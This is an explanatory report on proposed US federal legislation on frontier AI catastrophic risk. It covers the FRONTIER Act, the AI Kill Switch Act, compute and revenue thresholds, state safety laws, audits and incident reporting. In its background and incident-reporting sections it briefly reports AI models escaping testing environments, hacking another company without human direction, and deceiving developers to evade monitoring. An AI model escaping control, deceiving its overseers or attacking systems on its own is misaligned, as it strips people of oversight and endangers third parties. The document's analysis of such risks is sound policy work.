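# Federal rules for frontier AI risk and shared evaluation protocols among allied governments

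## Background: frontier AI risk, testing bodies and the federal proposals

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write software, answer research questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. As of 6 December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on the risk that such a model could contribute to a disaster. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and members of Congress and the White House have proposed competing federal plans, many of which would displace those state laws. Several governments have also set up public institutes that test models for dangerous abilities, and the institutes have started looking for common methods. Their work overlaps with the proposed rules because most of the rules would require somebody to measure how dangerous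 a model is, and the methods for doing so are still at an early stage.

### Frontier models and the harms at issue

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, using a large body of data. Lawmakers use the amount of arithmetic this takes as a proxy for how capable the finished model is likely to be. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading House bill in the U.S. Congress, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in just under twelve days. The count includes the first training run as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape how a model behaves). The model must also be a "foundation model", one that learned from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks, so a giant weather-forecasting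 model would not qualify. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model of this size, before it has anything to release.

These rules do not cover most AI harms. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Falling share prices do not count as property damage. Small harms that build up over months, such as a long run of modest frauds, count toward these thresholds only if they form one incident.

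The definition also requires the model to have contributed in one of three ways. The first is giving someone help, of a kind not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. A developer can defend itself by showing that a textbook or website already holds much the same information, but not by showing that a rival's foundation model would have given the same answer. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight, either to mount a cyberattack or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user, which counts only if it also carries the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

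Autonomous cyberattacks have already happened on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

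### Evaluations and the institutes that run them

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as planning the steps of a virus synthesis. Others examine what it tends to do unprompted, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them.

In a simple hacking test, a tester builds a closed network of virtual computers, leaves a security flaw in one of them and hides a secret string of characters on that computer. The model gets a command line, a limit on the number of steps and an instruction to retrieve the string. The tester repeats the exercise and records the share of attempts in which the model succeeds.

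Even this small test can produce very different results. Suppose the model succeeds in one attempt out of five. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the model as capable when any of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A laboratory could report 20% and a government institute 89% for the same model on the same task, and both would be right. Better tools or a better prompt would change both figures. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best, and a low score may mean only that they did too little of it.

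Evaluations carry some risk of their own. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Rep. Erin Houchin (R-Ind.) as saying that an advanced system had escaped "its own developer's testing environment" the same week the bill was introduced. The bill would require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would exempt deception inside an evaluation designed to provoke it, so that careful testing does not routinely generate incident reports.

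The two main public testing bodies in this report are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI tests AI models and works on standards. It is an office of the Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was called the US AI Safety Institute from its start in 2023 until June 2025. UK AISI also dates from 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both belong to a wider network of national AI institutes. Congress has never established CAISI by statute. A bill drafted in June 2026 would have done so, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Congresswoman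 Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, instead gives the main regulatory powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. The resulting displacement of state law is called preemption, and it can happen in more than one way.

In express preemption, Congress includes a clause in a statute that displaces state law. The FRONTIER Act has such a clause, which would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state law without relying on such a clause, either because a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

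The other two terms concern state authority. A federal floor is a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force, while a federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does.

Suppose a federal statute gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a state gave them three. The state deadline would remain in force if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. If the statute had no preemption clause, the state deadline would probably still apply, because a developer could comply with both laws by reporting within three days. The exception would be if a judge concluded that Congress had chosen 15 days as a deliberate balance and that a shorter limit upset it.

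Much of the current argument depends on these distinctions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complaining that the June draft would turn a floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile tried to use conflict preemption without waiting for a new statute. On 1 July it voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

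### The federal proposals

The earliest of the main proposals focused on government testing. In September 2025 two senators unveiled the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days, with both standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Developers above a set computing threshold would have to take part before bringing a model to market, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

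The White House, by contrast, worried that states were regulating too much. An earlier attempt to limit state regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the administration tried again with a legislative framework that recommended Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers both attempts.

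The Great American AI Act combined federal safety rules with limits on the states. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released it in June as a 269-page discussion draft that also covered research funding, school curricula and job training. Because the draft covered so many subjects, a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills and routed each by subject, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The catastrophic-risk provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July.

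On the same day, two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

Two more documents came out on 19 November, after the midterm elections, and both lean toward leaving states room to regulate. Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws survive. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs described as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Neither document is a bill yet. Trahan had not released the full text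 of hers by the end of November, and Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still taking advice on theirs.

| Date | Proposal | Put forward by | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sept 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Mandatory Energy Department testing before release |
| 20 March 2026 | Legislative framework | White House | One light national standard |
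| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Safety rules for frontier developers; a three-year bar on state laws about model development |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan, with four others | Publication, audits, incident reports and emergency orders; a ceiling on matching state rules |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | A working off switch, and federal power to order its use |
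| 19 Nov 2026 | Revision of the FRONTIER Act (summary only) | Rep. Trahan | A federal floor in place of the ceiling |
| 19 Nov 2026 | SAFE AI Act (outline only) | Reps. Jacobs (D-Calif.), Maloy (R-Utah) and Beyer (D-Va.) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, over a federal floor |

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a different SAFE AI Act, proposed by Sen. Mark Warner (D-Va.), which would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. The survey also covers proposals well outside the range of those in the table. Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Sens. Hawley and Chris Murphy (D-Conn.) have a bill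 that would let victims of hacking incidents sue the developers and operators of the AI agents involved. Compared with these bills, the FRONTIER Act is a middle course. It would allow development to continue, and it would mostly require the largest companies to write down how they manage the danger and let outsiders check.

### Where the bills stand

The House Science Committee approved its parts of the June package over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The day before, more than a hundred House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could be recombined into one bill in time for a floor vote in December. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from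 both parties by mid-November. Press coverage up to 4 December mentions no floor vote on it or on any other proposal in the table.

In recent weeks Congress has acted on the electricity demand of data centers, which is a separate matter from catastrophic risk from the models they run. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that President Trump signed a bipartisan law on 3 December that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The law requires new data centers to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own supply.

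The annual defense bill comes closer to the subject. Because it passes every year, members try to attach measures that might not pass alone. The version the House passed in July would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators have since agreed to add three measures on exports to China, covering advanced chips, the tracking of chips sent abroad and the machines that make them. The last lawmaker whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but the final text is not yet public. The reports don't list rules for frontier developers or preemption of state law among the additions. Both will probably stay out of the bill, though a late addition is possible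 until the text is published.

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries (D-N.Y.), who is in line to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because it would cut into their jurisdiction.

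The election has already strained the main bipartisan partnership. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may push her revised FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The changes include the federal floor, wider incident reporting, and new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her party's new majorities put her in a stronger position than in July, when any bill needed the consent of a Republican House, but they do not guarantee that the bill will pass.

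Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a united Democratic caucus would still need four Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary arguing for strong federal action, Wiblin writes that this is probably within reach because several Republican senators already favor AI legislation. A presidential veto would be harder to overcome. Wiblin describes Trump as firmly opposed to binding AI regulation, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Based on the November results, that means every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be hard at current levels of concern unless the rules are weakened until they do little. He lists must-pass legislation as one way around a veto, and the chip-export measures are now taking that route.

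## Which models and companies the rules would cover

The main federal bills use the computing power needed to train a model to decide whether its developer has any duties, and money to decide how heavy those duties are. The model's danger matters only later, when the bills set out which risks the developer must manage. The rules would therefore cover a harmless model that took enough computing power to train, but not a dangerous one that took less.

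### Training compute

The 10^26-operation figure is older than any of these bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. State laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and so does Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

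Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate which side of the line it falls on:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 is a rule of thumb. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and N includes only these "active" parameters.

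Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, which is over the threshold. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on the same data takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold, so its developer would have no obligations under the rules. That model would still exceed the European Union's threshold, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives as 10^25.

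The formula covers only the original training run, while the FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the smaller model to cross the threshold, this later training would have to use another 7.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times as many as the original run used.

### Revenue and development spending

Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of income, and must report new models and serious incidents. A "large" frontier developer had gross revenues of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A "very large" frontier developer had gross revenues of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.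 It must also add a licensed independent verifier.

The 36-month window moves forward on the first day of each month. Spending on training, security and evaluation counts regardless of how the company accounts for it, and so does spending by affiliates. Read literally, though, the bill before the U.S. Congress defines affiliates only by control exercised through an intermediary, so a laboratory's direct owner might not count. This is probably a drafting error. Some of the bill's cross-references are also broken, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

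The June draft classified companies by revenue alone. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the prior calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would include a similar number of companies, roughly five according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute.

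A revenue test alone misses companies that train frontier models before they earn much. Under the June draft, a laboratory funded by investors could have trained such models without any obligations. The Canary Institute's post gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which it describes as worth $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue test for its lowest tier but keeps it for the higher ones. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still escape the top tier. It would also escape the middle tier and have only the lightest duties.

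King would have Congress count a developer as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would cover the research venture, but it would also put a retailer or bank with $5 billion in sales into the top tier for training a single frontier model. Using the spending threshold alone seems better. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers in the announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte by saying that tying coverage to heavy research spending spares smaller innovators, but the spending threshold does that on its own. Requiring high revenue as well only protects companies that spend enormous sums and sell little, and it is hard to see why they need protection.

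### The Kill Switch Act's test

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same sum, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

How the $100 million threshold compares with 10^26 operations depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Then $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds are nearly equal. If the rent falls to $1.50, the same money buys 2.4 × 10^26 operations. A dollar threshold therefore allows more computation as hardware gets cheaper, unless someone resets it. The bill directs the Homeland Security Department to update its definitions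 within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, but doesn't specify whether the updates should raise or lower the thresholds.

The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The conditions apply to the system's operator, so a firm could be covered if its product earns enough, even if the product is built on another company's model. A laboratory would not be covered for its best model if it used that model only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill, involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

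The table applies the three sets of tests to hypothetical companies, each of which has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing.

| Company | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory: no revenue, $12 billion of AI spending in three years | Outside | Lightest tier | Outside |
| Young AI company: $70 million revenue last year, $100 million in three years, $3 billion of AI spending | Frontier developer | Large | Outside |
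| Retailer with a model for its own use: $100 billion revenue a year, $600 million of AI spending in three years | Large | Lightest tier | Outside |
| Leading AI company: $20 billion revenue last year, mostly from hosted access to the model, and $40 billion of AI spending in three years | Large | Very large | Inside |

### Dangerous models below the line

The Under Secretary who would run the FRONTIER Act could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Allowing increases makes sense because a fixed computing threshold would cover more developers each year, many of them well behind the leaders by then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median projections of 81 models above 10^26 operations and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

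But improving efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a developer could match the trillion-parameter model above a year later with 6 × 10^25 operations, and would have no obligations under the rules. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting each threshold, which makes little sense when the Under Secretary can only raise it. King wants the official to be able to raise or lower the threshold, while the Canary Institute's post proposes allowing only reductions.

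Developers can also get more ability out of less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more computing when the model runs. The FRONTIER Act's cumulative count addresses some of this, because a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one very large training run into several smaller ones. It does little about changes that need little computing. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a developer could fine-tune the 200-billion-parameter model many times without approaching the threshold.

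Distillation is even harder to count. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost. The bill counts the small model's own training but doesn't mention the large model's. Even a very large developer could leave such a model out of its safety framework, which has to cover only its frontier models.

More computing at run time can also raise a model's performance with no further training, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* found no threshold regime that attaches a duty to this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might match one above it this way, although many techniques of the time stopped improving results past a certain point, however much computing was added. That paper suggests a second, lower threshold,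 perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose later training equips them to use a lot of run-time computing. The 200-billion-parameter model would exceed it by a factor of 24. Many other models would exceed it too, since 10^24 operations cost only about $830,000 at the $3 rent used above. The rule would then cover startups and some university groups as well as a handful of giant companies.

Another option is to add run-time computing to the total and have cloud companies keep track of it, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes. The paper concedes that this is more intrusive, because someone has to learn what customers use the computing for. The total would also reflect a model's popularity more than its danger. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model would have to produce 60 trillion tokens to match the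 computing used to train it. A popular chatbot could reach that number by answering ordinary questions. A would-be attacker who had the model spend 100 million tokens on one hard problem would use about 1/600,000 as much computing.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", a way of picking out models for closer study. Their great advantage over capability tests is that they can be applied before a model exists. A developer has to plan a huge training run and book the chips, so it knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, and a government can ask for a risk assessment at that point. The burden also falls on few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies carry out frontier training runs, once or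 twice a year each. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2025) call compute an "excellent initial filter" and recommend capability evaluations as a complement.

This is a good defense of having a compute threshold, but a weaker defense of the FRONTIER Act's version, which provides no other way to cover a model below the threshold. King suggests that the Commerce Department designate rigorous benchmarks and that any foundation model scoring high enough on one of them count as a frontier model, regardless of how much compute its training used. Somebody would have to test the smaller models, and a careless test would miss capabilities, since scores depend heavily on elicitation. Developers also wouldn't learn that they were covered until after training. As a supplement to the compute threshold, though, the benchmarks would cover capable models trained with too little compute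 to meet it.

A more radical option is to define the rules by company instead of by model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology changes too fast for model-based rules and that companies are a more durable target for regulation. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, since its upper tiers depend on a company's finances, but only companies that train a frontier model can enter them. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball includes a test based on users instead of computing power, set at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year. This test would be easy to check, but it would miss a secretive laboratory with no product.

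### Open-weight and foreign models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, alter and run. The FRONTIER Act's definitions cover these models. The Act defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is more direct, as its ban on deployment by noncompliant developers extends to open-source release, according to Biometric Update.

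Neither approach does much about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it is less clear what happens when one company fine-tunes another's frontier model. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing from the original training run along with any later work, so the altered model is presumably still a frontier model. The definitions leave open whether the second company has "trained" that model when it contributed perhaps 1% of the computing. If so, a startup that adapts a large open-weight model could have to file federal reports.

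The bill covers foreign developers if they operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company offering its model to Americans. Proving that the model crossed the bill's threshold would be hard, because the US government has no easy way to inspect training records in China, and a fine means little to a company with no American assets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes leverage that the bill lacks, by making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme.

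Rep. Lieu has said that the Kill Switch Act as written would not affect open-weight models. His reason, given in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), is that once the weights are on the internet, people can change the model however they like and the original company cannot fix it. He made the remark while officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were catching up with American ones. He is right about developers that only publish weights, but the bill would seem to cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive open-weight model, because the bill's tests apply to the operator.

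### Which harms count as catastrophic

For developers covered by the FRONTIER Act, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what their safety frameworks must address and when the government may intervene. The definition's casualty and damage thresholds apply to a single incident. The June draft had similar thresholds without the single-incident limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so slow, cumulative harm was more likely to count.

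The list of ways a model can contribute excludes more cases than the numerical thresholds do. It omits conventional weapons, so a model that helped someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives would not be covered, even if 200 people died. The crimes that count when a model acts without human oversight, such as murder and assault, generally require intent. An AI system that ran a chemical plant and killed 60 people through an error therefore might not qualify, unless it had also evaded someone's control.

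The bill then excludes three kinds of risk. One is the risk from information already public in a "substantially similar" form. Much will depend on what that phrase means, and the definition does not settle it. For example, the steps for making a pathogen may be scattered across a hundred scientific papers. If a model collects them, puts them in order and explains why an experiment failed, its output is arguably not substantially similar to anything public, but a developer could argue that it is.

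Harm from a model combined with other software is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion adds little, since the basic test already requires a material contribution.

The exclusion for the federal government's lawful activity matters more. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to choose targets, the resulting deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the developer's framework would not have to address them. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or anyone who steals the model.

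The bill also leaves a gap for financial losses because it doesn't mention lost wages or sales. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data probably counts, but a cyberattack that closed ports for a week could cost far more than $1 billion and damage very little property. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower and broader threshold for a system's unintended conduct, at ten deaths or $100 million in "economic damages".

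## What developers must publish and report

Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would restate most of those duties in federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three that has so far required companies to publish or report anything. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

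Illinois has the newest law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

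### The state laws

The three laws are so similar that a company covered by one will almost certainly be covered by the others. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them point by point. All three impose their heaviest duties only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard because companies release the same models throughout the country.

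The core requirements are the same in each law. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is a written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The table compares these duties with those in the FRONTIER Act, whose definition of a large developer is based on AI spending as well as revenue.

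| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit 1 Jan 2028 | Not enacted |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, with minimum contents set by regulation |
| Report at each release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
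| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at risk |
| Internal use of models | Quarterly risk summary to the state | Framework must cover it | Quarterly risk summary to the state | Quarterly risk summary to the Commerce Department |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
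| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

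Few events would trigger the incident reporting deadlines, even though the deadlines look strict. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law counts stolen model weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum describes actual harm as a feature of the state definitions generally. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt, and by then the thieves might have had the model for months.

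The exception is deception of the kind the FRONTIER Act also covers, which a developer must report even when nobody has been harmed.

The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, which is probably its biggest improvement on the state laws. The June draft had already dropped it but, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, also left out deception and gave developers 15 days to report. The July bill put deception back and cut the deadline to 72 hours.

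### The federal framework and audit

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on the minimum contents of a framework. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that came later.

The bill before the U.S. Congress lists nine subjects that a framework must cover. The central ones concern the developer's risk thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must explain how it sets these thresholds, how it tests whether a model has reached them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unpublished weights, responds to incidents, makes sure its staff follow the framework, adopts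 widely accepted practices, and keeps the framework up to date.

The developer chooses the thresholds. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, while another might do so only once the model can design a new one. Both frameworks would satisfy the statute unless the regulations ruled one out.

A developer must also comply with its framework, so its promises become legal duties. But it can change the framework without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. A company whose new model was about to cross one of its thresholds could raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later. The regulations could close this gap by requiring notice before a change, but the bill doesn't oblige the Under Secretary to do that.

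Every year a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer may require the work to happen on its premises and forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

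According to Latham & Watkins, an Illinois auditor will assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes reporting incidents on time and publishing accurate release reports. The federal audit would be narrower, checking only whether the developer followed its framework. If the framework vaguely promised to "respond appropriately" to incidents, a federal auditor might not count a late report to the government as a departure from it.

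Finding auditors may also take time. Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies. The FRONTIER Act would give existing large developers 12 months to prepare, compared with the roughly 18 months Illinois gave developers.

### Reports at release

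A developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Much of the required content is basic: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. The more useful part summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. These summaries would have to be machine-readable, which would let researchers compare many models without copying figures out of PDFs.

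Every frontier developer has this duty, including those in the lightest tier. But the bill ties the risk assessments to the developer's framework, and only large developers need one. A research laboratory with no revenue could therefore publish a complete report with nothing about catastrophic risk.

Developers can publish the report when they release the model, which gives outsiders no time to act on it beforehand. If they also publish the model's weights, a warning on release day comes too late to keep the weights off the internet.

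The bill forbids developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements in these reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover frameworks or incident reports. A lie in a confidential report to the Commerce Department would probably still break the general federal law against false statements to the government. A misleading framework is harder to deal with, since the developer publishes it without swearing to it before any official.

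Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, safety measures, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The audit provisions entitle the attorney general, who would bring any lawsuit, only to the redacted report. For the separate reviews of very large developers, the bill gives the attorney general the full text and lets officials challenge a redaction as too broad. Extending both rules to ordinary audits would be easy, and their omission looks like an oversight.

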